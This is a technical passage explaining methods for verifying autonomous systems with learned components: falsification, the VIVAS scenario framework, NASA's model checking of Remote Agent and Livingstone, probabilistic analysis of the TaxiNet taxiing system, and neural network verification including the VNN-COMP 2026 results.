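The value is positive if the robot kept to the rule and negative if it broke it. If three runs have smallest gaps of 2.0, 0.9 and 0.6 metres, all three pass, but their robustness falls from 1.5 to 0.4 to 0.1. An optimiser finds changes in the person's speed or direction that lower the value, then tries more of the same kind. It stops when a run's value falls below zero or the budget runs out. A run with a negative value provides a complete recording of the failure, much like a model checker's counterexample. If the search finds no violation, one may still exist.

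In *Architectural Transformations and Emerging Verification Demands in AI-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*, Yusuf and Gaaloul (2025) tested whether falsification works as well on learned controllers as on conventional ones. They used two simulation models each of a fuel control system, a wind turbine and a steam condenser, one with a conventional controller and one with a controller trained by reinforcement learning. The falsification tool S-TaLiRo then searched for violations of eight requirements, making 30 attempts of up to 300 simulations each.

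An average of 26.25 out of 30 attempts found a violation with the conventional controllers, compared with 18.25 with the learned ones. Yusuf and Gaaloul report in their text that seven requirements were violated with the conventional controllers and five with the learned ones, but their results table lists eight and six. On the steam condenser, the tool took an average of 0.2 seconds to find a violation with the conventional controller and 73.9 seconds with the learned ones.

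Yusuf and Gaaloul conclude that falsification is less effective on learned controllers and needs adapting. Their figures could also mean that the learned controllers commit fewer violations, leaving fewer to find. The steam condenser offers some evidence for their view, because all four learned versions violated the requirement and the tool took far longer to discover this. Networks may also make it harder for the optimiser to tell when a run is close to a violation. If a tiny change in the light flips the camera's answer from "occupied" to "clear", the runs just before the flip look safe, and their robustness doesn't show that a violation is near.

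### VIVAS

A falsifier varies the details of a scenario that somebody has already described. The VIVAS framework also generates the scenarios, and uses a model checker to do it. A consortium of Solenix, Fondazione Bruno Kessler and Trasys developed it for the European Space Agency between May 2022 and June 2023, as Solenix's *VIVAS Executive Summary Report* (2023) recounts. It works in four steps:

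- An engineer writes a simplified symbolic model of the machine and its surroundings, along with a list of situations worth testing. For each situation, the model checker receives the claim that it can never occur. If the claim is false, the counterexample is a sequence of events that produces the situation, and this becomes an abstract scenario.
- A second program turns each abstract scenario into one or more concrete ones. Where the model has only "dusk", for instance, the program picks an exact time.
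- A detailed simulator runs each concrete scenario with the actual trained components inside.
- A monitor checks the recorded run twice, for violations of the safety property and for whether the planned situation came about.

If the planned situation did not occur, the run does not count towards coverage, the share of listed situations that the simulator reproduced. VIVAS still reports any violation. Because the verdict comes from the simulated run, the model checker can use a crude or even mistaken model of the learned part, which gets around the problem of the missing camera rule. A poor model wastes runs and leaves situations untested, but it does not cause a crash to be recorded as a pass.

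The consortium first applied VIVAS to a simulated planetary rover that photographs the ground as it drives and looks for unusual objects. ESA's *Verification and Validation of Autonomous Systems* (2023), the project's final presentation, reports 108 simulations, one for each combination of two routes, three times of day, six positions and three kinds of object. The rover detected the object in 60 of them, a rate of 0.55, below the 0.80 specified for the network on its own. It also raised five false alarms in 132 images without an unusual object, a rate of 0.04 against a specified 0.16. The presentation advises caution about the false-alarm result because the terrain was only a three-by-three grid.

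From the network's own figures alone, an engineer would have expected about 86 detections. The drop to 60 is too large to put down to chance, and ESA attributes it to uncertainties and inaccuracies that emerge when the network works as part of the rover. The presentation suggests that, since false alarms were rarer than expected, the engineers could lower the detection threshold and accept more false alarms to reduce misses.

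In *System-level simulation-based verification of Autonomous Driving Systems with the VIVAS framework*, Goyal, Griggio and Tonetta moved the method to CARLA, a widely used driving simulator. They placed the car under test in the middle lane of a motorway with another car on each side. Each scenario specifies where the two other cars are around the test car at one moment and again at a later one. Each car can be in any of eight cells at each moment, which gives 8⁴ = 4,096 combinations. They selected 144, partly by leaving out mirror images, and ran each in four kinds of weather and from three starting positions. This made 1,728 runs for each of four AI drivers, all from the top six of a public CARLA ranking.

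| AI driver | Scenarios reproduced (of 144) | Runs with a front collision (of 1,728) | Runs that did not reach the goal (of 1,728) | Reproduced scenarios with a front collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interfuser | 90 | 253 | 229 | 32 |
| TF++ | 86 | 228 | 230 | 24 |
| TCP | 64 | 19 | 1,020 | 1 |
| LAV | 35 | 222 | 743 | 5 |

TCP had by far the fewest collisions because it stopped whenever another car approached in the next lane. It did well on the safety property but failed at its job, which is why Goyal and colleagues also checked whether each car reached its goal.

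In one of Interfuser's collisions, at night in the rain, one car moved in ahead of it and a second then cut in closely from the right. Interfuser was still accelerating when the second car was already in its lane, and it braked only after the impact. The same abstract scenario caused no collision in the other three weather conditions, so a tester who had tried it only at noon would have recorded a pass.

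The collision counts do not predict how often these systems would crash on a road, because Goyal and colleagues deliberately chose awkward scenarios. None of the four drivers reproduced all 144 of them, partly because cars in the simulator could brake at up to 15 metres per second squared, while the symbolic model capped braking at 4.6. The AI drivers also did not hold the steady speed assumed in the model, so the other cars arrived too early or too late. At least 54 of the chosen scenarios therefore remained untested for every driver, in addition to the 3,952 that the researchers had left out.

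### Rare events and retraining

Critics of testing argue that all these methods can miss a fatal situation that nobody anticipated. Random sampling mostly finds common failures, a scenario library contains only the situations its creators thought of, and an optimiser searches only among the quantities they allowed to vary. Critics add that when the developer retrains the network, the evidence collected so far applies to a version that is no longer in use.

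Simulation works well for rare events that testers can name. If a dangerous cut-in happens once in 10,000 miles of driving, a simulator can stage one in every run. If the car then crashes in one run out of 1,000, the estimate is one crash from this cause per 10 million miles. At ten minutes a run, a single computer can make 1,000 runs in a week, whereas a road test would have to cover 10 million miles to encounter as many cut-ins. The accuracy of the estimate depends on the figure for how often cut-ins happen and on how closely the simulator matches the real car and road.

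No such calculation is possible for events that nobody has listed, because a tester cannot stage them. The tester can only run the machine in real conditions and count the unlisted events that occur. If none occur in t hours, the bound on their rate is again 3/t. Simulation can therefore replace much of the real-world testing for known hazards, but unknown ones still require the long test campaigns that Butler and Finelli considered infeasible at the highest levels of reliability.

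A scenario library remains more useful after retraining than a mileage record does. The 144 scenarios came from the symbolic model, not from any of the AI drivers, so a developer can rerun them on each new version. Solenix recommended making VIVAS part of the retraining and release cycle. Goyal and colleagues' simulations took five to ten minutes each, so the full set of 1,728 runs would take six to twelve days on one computer and less time on several. The developer must not train the network on the same scenarios, because a good result would then show only that the network had learned the test.

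Mileage is harder to collect again after each software update. A fleet that drives 2 million miles a week and receives new software once a month collects nearly 9 million miles on each version. Human drivers would cause about seven injuries over that distance, which is enough to detect a version that is much more dangerous than they are. Comparing death rates would require the fleet to run the same version for more than two and a half years.

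## The case for model checking the decision-making

Retraining a warehouse robot's camera network does not change the rule that decides when to brake. Advocates of model checking therefore represent the trained network, the sensors and the surroundings with much simpler models, and check the decision-making part against every sequence of events the models allow. After retraining, engineers only have to update the model of the network and run the check again.

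The approach works only if engineers can separate the system's decision-making from its perception. NASA researchers tried it in the late 1990s on spacecraft software whose decision-making was already complex but contained no trained networks.

### Remote Agent

NASA launched Deep Space 1 in October 1998 to test new technologies for later missions. One of them was Remote Agent, a program that could run the spacecraft without step-by-step commands from Earth. A planner turned mission goals into sequences of tasks, an executive carried them out, and a diagnosis system called Livingstone identified failed components. All three relied on rules and models that people had written.

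In April and May 1997, researchers at NASA's Ames Research Center checked the core of the executive with SPIN, a model checker that visits states one at a time. *Formal Analysis of the Remote Agent Before and After Flight*, by Havelund, Lowry and colleagues, describes the work. The executive ran many tasks at once, and two tasks could have conflicting needs, such as when one needed a camera on and the other needed it off. Each task therefore had to lock a condition in a shared table before bringing it about. A background process, the daemon, compared the table with the actual state of the spacecraft and interrupted any task whose condition no longer held.

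The researchers stated two requirements. A task must release all its locks before it ends, and if a locked condition fails, every task that relies on it must eventually stop. In temporal logic, the requirement about failed conditions is

G (broken → F informed)

where → means "if … then". They condensed about 3,000 lines of Lisp into a 500-line model with only a few tasks and conditions. SPIN typically explored between 3,000 and 200,000 states, depending on the version of the model, in 0.5 to 20 seconds.

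The check revealed five errors in the program. One violated the rule about releasing locks, three violated the rule about failed conditions, and one merely made the program run some code twice. The four serious ones were concurrency errors, which appear only when the steps of different processes interleave in an unlucky order.

One of them was in the daemon. When it had nothing to do, the daemon went to sleep until a signal announced a change. A counter recorded every change, so that the daemon could tell before going to sleep whether it had missed one. SPIN found a sequence in which it missed one anyway:

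1. The daemon compares the table with the spacecraft and finds no problem.
2. It reads the counter, which shows no new changes.
3. A condition fails. The counter goes up and a signal goes out, but the daemon is not yet asleep, so the signal has no effect.
4. The daemon goes to sleep, and the failure goes unnoticed.

The researchers suggested making steps 2 and 4 a critical section, a piece of code that other processes cannot interrupt.

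Remote Agent took control of Deep Space 1 on 17 May 1999. About 20 hours later, with 70 per cent of its objectives complete, the executive stopped. Two tasks were in deadlock, each waiting for an event that only the other could send. The same gap between reading a counter and going to sleep had caused it, in a part of the executive that programmers had written after the 1997 check. More than 300 hours of system-level testing on the ground had not triggered it.

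The flight team found the cause the same day and completed the remaining objectives on Friday. Over the following weekend, the Ames researchers tried to find the error from the source code, without knowing where it was. One group picked out about 700 suspicious lines, and another wrote a small model of them in Java. On Sunday morning, their tool Java PathFinder, which translated Java programs into SPIN's language, reported the deadlock.

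The 1997 check is good evidence that model checking can find concurrency errors that testing misses. The developers acknowledged that testing would probably not have found them, and the flight showed that an error of this kind can stop a spacecraft's software. The weekend experiment is weaker evidence, because members of both groups recognised the pattern from 1997 and used the model checker to confirm a suspicion. Nobody checked the whole executive on either occasion. Building the 1997 model took about 12 person-weeks and checking it took about one, and the researchers had no resources for a full-scale effort.

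### Livingstone

Livingstone needed much less modelling work, because its engineers had already written a model for it to reason with. That model lists each component's possible modes. A valve, for example, can be open, closed, stuck open or stuck closed. When the valve is closed, the flow is zero. The command "open" moves it from closed to open, and it can fail at any moment.

Such a description is already close to what a model checker needs. Pecheur and Simmons's *From Livingstone to SMV* presents a program that translates Livingstone models and their requirements into the language of the SMV model checker, then translates any counterexample back. Engineers could also use ready-made checks, including one that a component never has two transitions enabled at once, which would force it into two modes at the same time. The translator exposed several minor errors in the Deep Space 1 models,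 which had already undergone extensive conventional testing.

NASA engineers also used it on a model of a plant for making rocket fuel from the Martian atmosphere. Pecheur's *Verification of Intelligent Control Software* reports that an early version had about 10¹⁷ states and that SMV returned a result in less than a minute. Pecheur and Simmons report the same time for a version with 10⁵⁰ states, after the variables were reordered. The most detailed figures come from Pecheur's 2001 slides, *Symbolic Model Checking of Domain Models for Autonomous Spacecrafts*. The full model had 7.16 × 10⁵⁵ reachable states, and standard SMV ran out of memory. A modified version of SMV took 29.14 seconds and 63.6 megabytes to check whether the components could reach each of their 163 modes. It removed 209 of the 588 yes/no variables because their values followed from others, as when a closed valve has zero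 flow.

Model checkers cannot necessarily handle every program with 10⁵⁵ states. The plant's model is enormous, but it can reach every state within three steps because almost any component can receive a command or fail at any time. The executive's model was much smaller, but its errors depended on long, specific sequences of events.

The check also assumes that Livingstone's reasoning engine works correctly and that the sensors provide enough information. A closed valve and a valve stuck closed give the same readings until someone tries to open it. Pecheur describes a way to look for such ambiguities. The checker runs two copies of the model side by side with the same commands and readings, and searches for a case where the copies are in situations the diagnosis system should tell apart.

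### Symbolic checking and partial-order reduction

SMV can handle so many states because it does not visit them individually. It represents a whole set of states by a formula, which it stores as a decision diagram of the kind that Burch and Clarke's group used in 1992. Let S(s) be true for every state s found so far, and R(s, s′) for every permitted step from s to s′. The states that the system can enter next are

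S′(s′) = ∃s (S(s) ∧ R(s, s′))

where ∃s means "there is a state s such that". The checker adds these states to S and repeats the calculation until the set stops growing.

Suppose a model has 50 closed valves, each with four modes, and each valve can independently receive a command or fail. After one step, the valves can be in any of 4⁵⁰ combinations, or about 10³⁰. A checker that visits states one at a time would never finish, but a formula can describe the whole set simply by allowing every valve to be in any mode. *Verification and Validation of Autonomy Software at NASA* (Pecheur) reports that SMV, which uses such formulas, took 0.05 seconds on a small planning model for a robot, while SPIN and Murphi, which list states individually, each took about 30 seconds. Formulas lose this advantage when the set of states has no short description.

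SPIN reduces the work differently, using partial-order reduction to avoid redundant orders of events. Ten actions that do not affect one another lead to the same final configuration in any order. If the property does not depend on the configurations in between, the checker can follow a single order and visit 11 configurations, including the start, instead of all 1,024. It must still try both orders of any two actions that do affect each other. In the daemon's case, a new event changes the counter that the daemon reads, so SPIN had to try the event both before and after the read.

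### Abstraction and refinement

Neither technique helps much if the model contains a number that can grow without limit, like the daemon's counter. For the weekend experiment, Havelund and colleagues let the counter run from 0 to 2 and then start again at 0. This kept the model small, but three new events would look like none, and nobody had proved that the shortcut preserved every error.

They then applied an abstraction tool that replaces such numbers with yes/no facts the user chooses, such as whether a task's stored count equals the current count. The tool works out how each program step can change the facts. Where the facts do not determine the outcome, the abstract model allows both possibilities, so it includes every behaviour of the original program and perhaps some others. If the abstract model never violates a safety property, the original never does either. A violation in the abstract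 model may be real or may come from one of the added behaviours.

Choosing the right facts takes skill. Counterexample-guided refinement automates the choice by learning from false alarms. Take a repaired task that reads the counter and goes to sleep in one uninterruptible step. The property is that it never goes to sleep while an event is waiting for it. The procedure is a loop:

1. **Abstract.** The model records only whether an event is waiting and whether the remembered count equals the current one. A new event changes "equal" to "different". Another event may then lead to either, because the model no longer contains the numbers.
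2. **Check.** The checker returns a counterexample in which two events arrive, the model goes from "equal" to "different" and back to "equal", and the task goes to sleep.
3. **Test the counterexample.** The program replays it with the actual numbers. The task remembers 0 and the counter goes from 0 to 1 to 2. As 2 differs from 0, the task stays awake, so this was a false alarm.
4. **Refine.** The abstract model had lost the information that the counter only goes up. The program adds a fact, whether the remembered count is lower than the current one, and returns to the check.

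A new event can no longer turn "lower" into "equal", so the property holds for any number of events. If the replay had succeeded, the engineer would have found a real error. The loop may never end when the original program has infinitely many states, because each refinement may lead to another false alarm.

### Checking agent programs directly

The Ames researchers spent most of their time translating Lisp into a model. Some programming languages for autonomous machines make this step unnecessary. In a belief-desire-intention program, beliefs record what the program takes to be true of its surroundings, desires are its goals, and intentions are the plans it has committed itself to. Because these are explicit in the program, an engineer can state requirements about them. For the warehouse robot, one might be

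G (believes a person is near → ¬ intends to go)

AJPF is a model checker for agent programs that builds on Java PathFinder. It runs the program itself and follows each choice the program could make. The engineer specifies what information may arrive from outside. With three yes/no reports, for example, the checker has up to eight combinations to try each time new information arrives. In *Using Agent JPF to Build Models for Other Model Checkers*, Dennis, Fisher and Webster (2013) extended AJPF to export the resulting models to SPIN and to PRISM, a probabilistic model checker. They argue that this makes checking more efficient and lets engineers state a wider range of properties.

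Such a check shows that the program acts correctly on its beliefs, but those beliefs may be false. If the camera misses somebody, the robot can satisfy the requirement above and still drive into them. If the model allows every possible miss, as the 12-state example did, almost no useful robot will pass. For a more informative result, an engineer needs to know how often the camera is wrong.

### Turning a confusion matrix into a model

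Probabilistic model checking computes the probability of an event in a model with random steps. An engineer can include a trained network in the model without describing its weights. A single table replaces both the camera and the network, and gives the probability of each network output in each true situation.

The probabilities come from a confusion matrix, a table that developers routinely use to assess a network. Each row stands for a true situation and each column for an answer. If C(s, y) is the number of test images from situation s to which the network gave answer y, then

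P(y given s) = C(s, y) ÷ (total of row s)

The size of this table depends on the number of situations and answers. It stays the same if the camera gets more pixels or the network gets more weights.

In *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023) applied the method to an experimental Boeing system that steers an aircraft along the centre line of a taxiway. Its 24-layer network, TaxiNet, takes colour images of 360 × 200 pixels and estimates from each one the aircraft's distance from the centre line and its heading angle. A controller uses these estimates to steer straight, left or right.

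The researchers divided the aircraft's position into five zones and its heading into three, and compiled confusion matrices from 11,108 images. This is the one for heading:

| True heading | Network's answer: straight | Network's answer: left | Network's answer: right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 4,748 (67.5%) | 2,139 (30.4%) | 148 (2.1%) |
| Left | 91 (4.3%) | 2,010 (95.7%) | 0 |
| Right | 744 (37.7%) | 211 (10.7%) | 1,017 (51.6%) |

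They combined these percentages with simple models of the controller and the aircraft's motion to form a Markov chain, a model in which the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current one. PRISM then computed the probability that an aircraft starting on the centre line and heading straight would either leave the taxiway, by straying more than 8 metres from the line, or turn by more than 35 degrees.

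Păsăreanu and colleagues present the resulting probabilities as charts, but their published model is small enough to work out the first two moves by hand. An aircraft that is centred and straight needs no correction, but the network's errors make it turn right with probability 0.266, which leaves it to the right of the line and heading right. Another error then makes it turn right again with probability 0.037, and in the model this second turn exceeds the 35-degree limit. Multiplying the two probabilities gives 0.0098, and the corresponding case on the left adds almost nothing, so the chance of an excessive turn within two moves is about 1 per cent in the model.

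That is very high for an aircraft, but it applies to a coarse model of an experimental system. Because the model divides the heading into three classes, a small error near a boundary becomes a wrong answer that changes the heading by a whole class. The calculation is more useful for comparing designs and finding weak points. Here, nearly all the risk comes from errors on the right. Păsăreanu and colleagues suggest that the camera's position may be responsible, and that developers could train the network on more varied situations.

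The study also compared the system with and without a run-time guard, which examines the network's internal values and rejects images the network is likely to get wrong. The guard accepted 9,125 of the 11,108 images. Of the headings for those images, 76 per cent were correct, compared with 70 per cent without the guard. In the hand calculation, the guard lowers the chance of an excessive turn within two moves from 0.98 to 0.43 per cent. The charts also show a lower probability of error with the guard.

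PRISM took less than 0.1 seconds to check the guarded model over a horizon of 30 steps. But the percentages are estimates from a limited number of images, so Păsăreanu and colleagues also used another tool, FACT, to compute confidence intervals for the final probabilities. FACT could not get beyond a horizon of four steps in two hours, and they reached four only by leaving out every error that had not occurred in the data. The network never mistook a left heading for a right one in 2,101 images, for example, but by the 3/n rule the true rate could still be as high as 0.14 per cent. In the one case where they could include such errors, the intervals hardly changed.

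### When one miss makes another more likely

The TaxiNet model draws each answer afresh, as if the network's mistake on one image made no difference to its chance of a mistake on the next. This can lead to serious underestimates. Suppose engineers redesign the warehouse robot so that it endangers a person only if the camera misses them in two successive frames, and the camera misses 1 per cent of people in any single frame. If the misses are independent, the probability of two in a row is

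0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001

But two successive frames show the same person in nearly the same posture and light, and a frozen network tends to give similar images the same answer. If a second miss follows a first half the time, the probability is

0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005

which is fifty times higher. With 1,000 approaches a day, the robot would endanger somebody five times a day instead of once every ten days. Both cameras have the same confusion matrix, since each misses 1 per cent of people.

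A model checker can handle this dependence if the engineer adds to the state whether the camera missed the person in the previous frame. After a miss, the model uses a miss rate of 50 per cent. After a correct detection, it uses about 0.5 per cent, which keeps the overall rate at 1 per cent. The engineer can estimate these rates only from image sequences, because unrelated pictures don't show what follows a miss. Without such evidence, the cautious assumption is that a second miss always follows the first, which gives a probability of 0.01 for two consecutive misses.

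The TaxiNet guard raises the same issue. When the guard rejects an image, the system takes another, and after ten rejections in a row the system gives up. The model gives each image a 17.9 per cent chance of rejection, whatever happened to the previous one, so the probability of ten in a row is about 3 in 100 million. But if the guard rejects an image because the sun is shining into the camera, it will probably reject the next nine as well.

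### Probabilities and the data behind them

Critics object that the probabilities in such a model hold only for the data they came from, just as a failure rate measured in testing holds only for conditions like those of the test. Păsăreanu and colleagues state that their analysis assumes the images represent those the aircraft will encounter and that conditions do not change over time. Confidence intervals do not correct for unrepresentative images, because they account only for the error from having too few.

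One reply is to build a separate table for each condition. Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025) report in *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* that TaxiNet estimated the heading correctly in 91.25 per cent of bright images but only 53.87 per cent of dark ones. A single table compiled from equal numbers of both would give about 73 per cent, which is too low for bright images and too high for dark ones.

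Watson and colleagues treat a journey as a series of stretches, each under one condition. For each stretch they calculate b, the probability of an error from every possible starting state, and A, the probabilities of ending the stretch in each of the safe states. Two stretches in succession then have the error probability

b₁ + A₁b₂

The aircraft either fails in the first stretch or gets through it and fails in the second. Watson and colleagues also provide rules that cap the error probability when the number and order of stretches aren't known in advance. The cap holds for any mixture of bright and dark stretches, but an expert still has to list the conditions and supply representative images for each, so the analysis doesn't cover fog unless it is on the list.

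Another reply is to do without probabilities and work out what the network must get right for the system to be safe. *Formal Verification Techniques for Vision-Based Autonomous Systems* (Mitra, Păsăreanu and colleagues, 2025) surveys several such methods. In one, the model checker first allows the network to produce any output, then derives the weakest conditions on its outputs under which the whole system is safe. Others use a perception contract, which limits how far the network's estimate may be from the truth in each situation. Engineers prove that the system is safe if the network satisfies the contract, and use data to assess whether it does. If the contract fails, they can narrow the permitted operating conditions and try again. Researchers have used this procedure to find the ranges of daylight and sun angle in which an automated landing system is safe.

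The safety proof in these methods does not depend on how often each kind of image occurs, but the evidence that a particular network meets the proof's conditions still does. Mitra and colleagues point out that nobody can formally verify a perception contract from the network alone, because the contract refers to the aircraft's true position, which is not among the network's inputs. The true position is also unavailable in service, so a monitor on the aircraft cannot directly check whether the network meets the contract. It can check conditions that refer only to the network's outputs, such as whether a sequence of estimates is one that the safety proof rules out.

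Either way, engineers can use the model to work out what evidence they need to collect. Suppose the redesigned warehouse robot is allowed to endanger at most one person in 10,000 approaches. If half of all first misses are followed by a second, the camera can miss at most 0.02 per cent of people in a single frame, and by the 3/n rule a tester needs 15,000 approaches without a miss to show this. Testing the robot as a whole would take 30,000, only twice as many. If she could assume that misses are independent, the camera could miss 1 per cent of people in a single frame, and she would need only 300 approaches. That assumption cuts the number of approaches by a factor of 50, but she would need separate evidence for it.

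## The case for verifying the trained network

A frozen network is a fixed mathematical function, and its developers know every weight. Advocates of neural network verification therefore prove properties of the function for every input in a stated range, including untested inputs. A confusion matrix, by contrast, records how often the network went wrong on collected images, and the evidence for a perception contract also comes from data.

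### What a proof about a network covers

Most of this research concerns networks built from rectified linear units, or ReLUs. These are neurons that replace a negative sum x with zero:

ReLU(x) = max(x, 0)

The unit is active if x is positive and inactive otherwise.

A property consists of an input region and a required output region. For the warehouse camera, the input region might contain every picture that differs from a photograph of a person by at most one shade of grey in each pixel. The required output would be a higher score for "occupied" than for "clear". *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (Isac, Refaeli and colleagues, 2025) explains that a verifier looks for an input in the region that violates the requirement. If it finds one, anyone can confirm the violation by running that input through the network. If it proves that none exists, the property holds for the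 whole region.

Verifying a trained network differs from classical model checking, which *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) describes as exploring all possible executions of a discrete model. A property of a network concerns a single pass from input to output, so it involves no sequence of steps and needs no temporal logic. The input region is usually continuous, so a program cannot list all its points. But both methods are automatic, cover every case, return a counterexample when the property fails, and face exponential growth.

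Some early researchers gave their networks to an existing model checker. According to Tran and Xiang (2020), in *Verification Approaches for Learning-Enabled Autonomous Cyber–Physical Systems*, this worked only for networks with at most 20 hidden units (those between the inputs and outputs). Larger networks needed their own verification methods.

### Bounds and splits

Two units are enough to show how these methods work. Let x be any number from −1 to 1, and let the network compute

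y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

The property to prove is that y never exceeds 1.5. Bound propagation carries ranges through the network instead of single numbers. Since x lies in [−1, 1], each ReLU has an output in [0, 1], and their sum lies in [0, 2]. The upper bound of 2 is above 1.5, so these ranges don't prove the property.

The bound is too loose because it adds the highest outputs of both units, which occur at different inputs, x = 1 and x = −1. Splitting the region at x = 0 removes the problem. ReLU(x) is zero on the left half and ReLU(−x) is zero on the right, so y lies in [0, 1] on both halves, which proves the property.

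Branch-and-bound repeats this procedure automatically:

1. Compute bounds on the output over the whole region.
2. If the bounds meet the requirement, the region is finished.
3. If some input in the region violates the requirement, report it as a counterexample.
4. Otherwise, split the region in two and start again with each half.

The verifier can split the range of an input, or it can split on a unit by treating its active and inactive cases separately. In the example, the two are equivalent. Splitting inputs works well when the network has only a few, but an image has thousands.

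Better bounds reduce the number of splits. If a unit's sum x lies between l and u, with l negative and u positive, its output is at least 0, at least x and at most

u(x − l) ÷ (u − l)

The upper bound is the straight line that joins the ends of the ReLU's graph. In the example, it gives ReLU(x) ≤ (x + 1)/2 and ReLU(−x) ≤ (1 − x)/2. When the verifier adds these two bounds, x cancels and y is at most 1, which proves the property without a split. Linear bounds succeed here because they keep track of how both units depend on x, which plain ranges do not.

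Linear bounds can still be too loose. The function ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 0.5) never exceeds 0.5 on the same region, but the bounds put its maximum at 0.75. The verifier has to split the problem into cases to prove that the function stays below 0.6.

### Why the worst case is exponential

Each ReLU is either active or inactive, so n units allow up to 2ⁿ combinations. For 300 units, that is 2³⁰⁰, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Within each combination the network is a linear function, which standard software can check quickly, but there are too many combinations to check them all. Tran and Xiang note that proving even simple properties of such networks is NP-complete, so no known method avoids exponential time in the worst case.

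In practice, bounds often settle most units before the verifier has to split. A small network from Isac and colleagues shows how. It has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each between 1 and 2, and three ReLUs:

v₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

v₂ = ReLU(−2v₁)

v₃ = ReLU(v₁)

y = v₂ + 2v₃

The three units allow up to eight combinations. But v₁ is never negative, so v₂ is always zero and v₃ always equals v₁. Only the first unit can be either active or inactive, which leaves two cases. If the property is only that y stays above −1, the verifier doesn't need to split into cases, because both terms of y are at least zero.

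A larger input region leaves more units undecided, so the difficulty of a proof depends on the size of the region as well as the size of the network.

### Reluplex and ACAS Xu

In 2017, Guy Katz and colleagues presented Reluplex, a verifier, and applied it to the neural networks of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Reluplex extends the simplex algorithm, a standard method for solving systems of linear constraints. It gives each ReLU one variable for its input and another for its output, and temporarily allows their values to violate the ReLU function. It then corrects mismatched pairs one at a time, splitting a ReLU into its active and inactive cases when necessary.

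ACAS Xu uses 45 networks, each with 300 ReLUs in six layers. Each network takes five inputs, which are the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), two angles and the speeds of both aircraft. It scores five advisories, such as "clear of conflict" or a turn, and the system issues the one with the lowest score.

One of the ten properties applies when the intruder is far away and much slower than the system's own aircraft. MathWorks' *Verify VNN-COMP Benchmark for ACAS Xu Neural Networks* defines this as a distance of at least 55,947.691 feet, a speed of at least 1,145 feet a second for the system's own aircraft and a speed of at most 60 feet a second for the intruder. Throughout this region, the score for "clear of conflict" must stay on the favourable side of a fixed threshold. A proof of the property covers every combination of distance, angle and speed in the region.

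Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that the original proofs took from seconds to days, and some never finished. The competition now allows 116 seconds for each of the 186 combinations of network and property.

### The 2026 competition

VNN-COMP has compared verifiers every year since 2020. Its organisers run all the tools on rented computers of equal cost. Each task, or instance, consists of a network, a property and a time limit. In 2026, the main track had 3,373 instances from 24 benchmarks of very different sizes.

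| Benchmark | Parameters per network | Inputs | What the tool must prove | Time limit | Instances |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | Suitable advisory scores over ranges of distance, angle and speed | 116 seconds | 186 |
| safeNLP (text classifiers) | 4,000 | 30 | The same label throughout a box around variants of a sentence | 20 seconds | 1,080 |
| CIFAR-100 (images) | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | An unchanged label after small pixel changes | 100 seconds | 200 |
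| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | An unchanged label when each pixel changes by at most 1/255 | 100 seconds | 200 |
| VGG16 (images) | 138 million | 150,528 | An unchanged label when one or more pixels change | 20 minutes on average | 18 |

The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 instances, or 94 per cent. It proved the property in 1,982 and found a counterexample in the other 1,182. It combines linear bounds with branch-and-bound and runs on graphics processors, which can handle many subregions at once. Vibecheck, which two developers built in two months with an AI coding assistant, came second with 3,108 instances.

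The 94 per cent figure depends on the mix of problems tested. Almost a third of the instances come from safeNLP, whose networks have a single hidden layer of 128 units, while about one in 200 comes from VGG16. A tool could fail on every VGG16 instance with little effect on its total. Ladner and colleagues also report that SuperSimple, a deliberately basic verifier that computes linear bounds but never splits, solved 1,551 instances, or 46 per cent, so nearly half of the problems did not need the more advanced methods.

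Image classifiers remain hard to verify even when their developers train them to make verification easier. One of the benchmarks, by Konstantin Kaulen, contains 60,000 problems from six such classifiers. α,β-CROWN had up to 1,000 seconds for each problem and ran out of time on 2,994. One classifier labelled 83.5 per cent of its test images correctly, but only 66.0 per cent were both labelled correctly and proven to keep that label when every pixel could change by up to 2/255 of the brightness scale. For a classifier trained to withstand changes of 8/255, the figures were 57.2 and 35.5 per cent.

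### Errors in the verifiers

A verifier is a complicated program and may contain bugs. The competition deducts 150 points for an incorrect result and awards 10 for a correct one. In 2026, the organisers recorded one result from the winner as incorrect or missing a counterexample. They recorded 94 such results from NeuralSAT, which came fourth, and 955 from Agate, whose developer blamed a last-minute bug in the code that writes out counterexamples.

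Rounding is a subtler source of error, because many verification methods assume exact arithmetic, while computers round every result, and not always in the same way. In 2025, the organisers of VNN-COMP found inputs that violated a property on one machine's hardware but not another's. These were borderline cases, but a verifier may also "prove" a property that the network narrowly violates when it runs.

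Counterexamples are easy to check, because anyone can run them through the network. A verdict that no counterexample exists can also be checked if the verifier writes down its proof. The proof lists every split and, for each final case, a combination of the linear constraints that yields a contradiction. A separate, much simpler program can then confirm each step. Such proofs tend to be extremely large. Isac and colleagues removed steps that the conclusion did not need, which reduced average proof size by 37 to 82 per cent, depending on the benchmark, and added 7 to 20 per cent to verification time. Ladner and colleagues name mandatory proofs as a long-term goal for the competition.

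### Local robustness and safety

Many of the image benchmarks test whether a network gives a picture the same label when its pixels change slightly. Researchers call this local robustness, and critics object that it is not the same as safety.

A proof of this kind covers a huge number of pictures. If each pixel in a 28 × 28 greyscale image can keep its shade or move one shade up or down, the image has 3⁷⁸⁴ possible versions, or about 10³⁷⁴, but they all look like the same photograph. If the warehouse lamps dim by 10 per cent, a pixel with a shade of 200 drops by about 20, and the new picture is far outside the region the proof covers. A picture of the same person in a different coat is further away still. Benchmarks that model more realistic changes keep them very small. MetaRoom, which models the movement of a robot's camera, includes shifts of a hundredth of a millimetre.

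Local robustness also doesn't show that a network classifies unlabelled pictures correctly. A network that output "clear" for every picture would be perfectly robust. The benchmarks avoid this problem by starting from pictures with known labels, but the proofs then apply only to those pictures and small changes to them.

Such proofs rule out the small, deliberately chosen changes that can fool a network even after it has passed thousands of tests with random noise. But they don't establish how often the camera will miss people in service, the number a probabilistic model of the robot needs.

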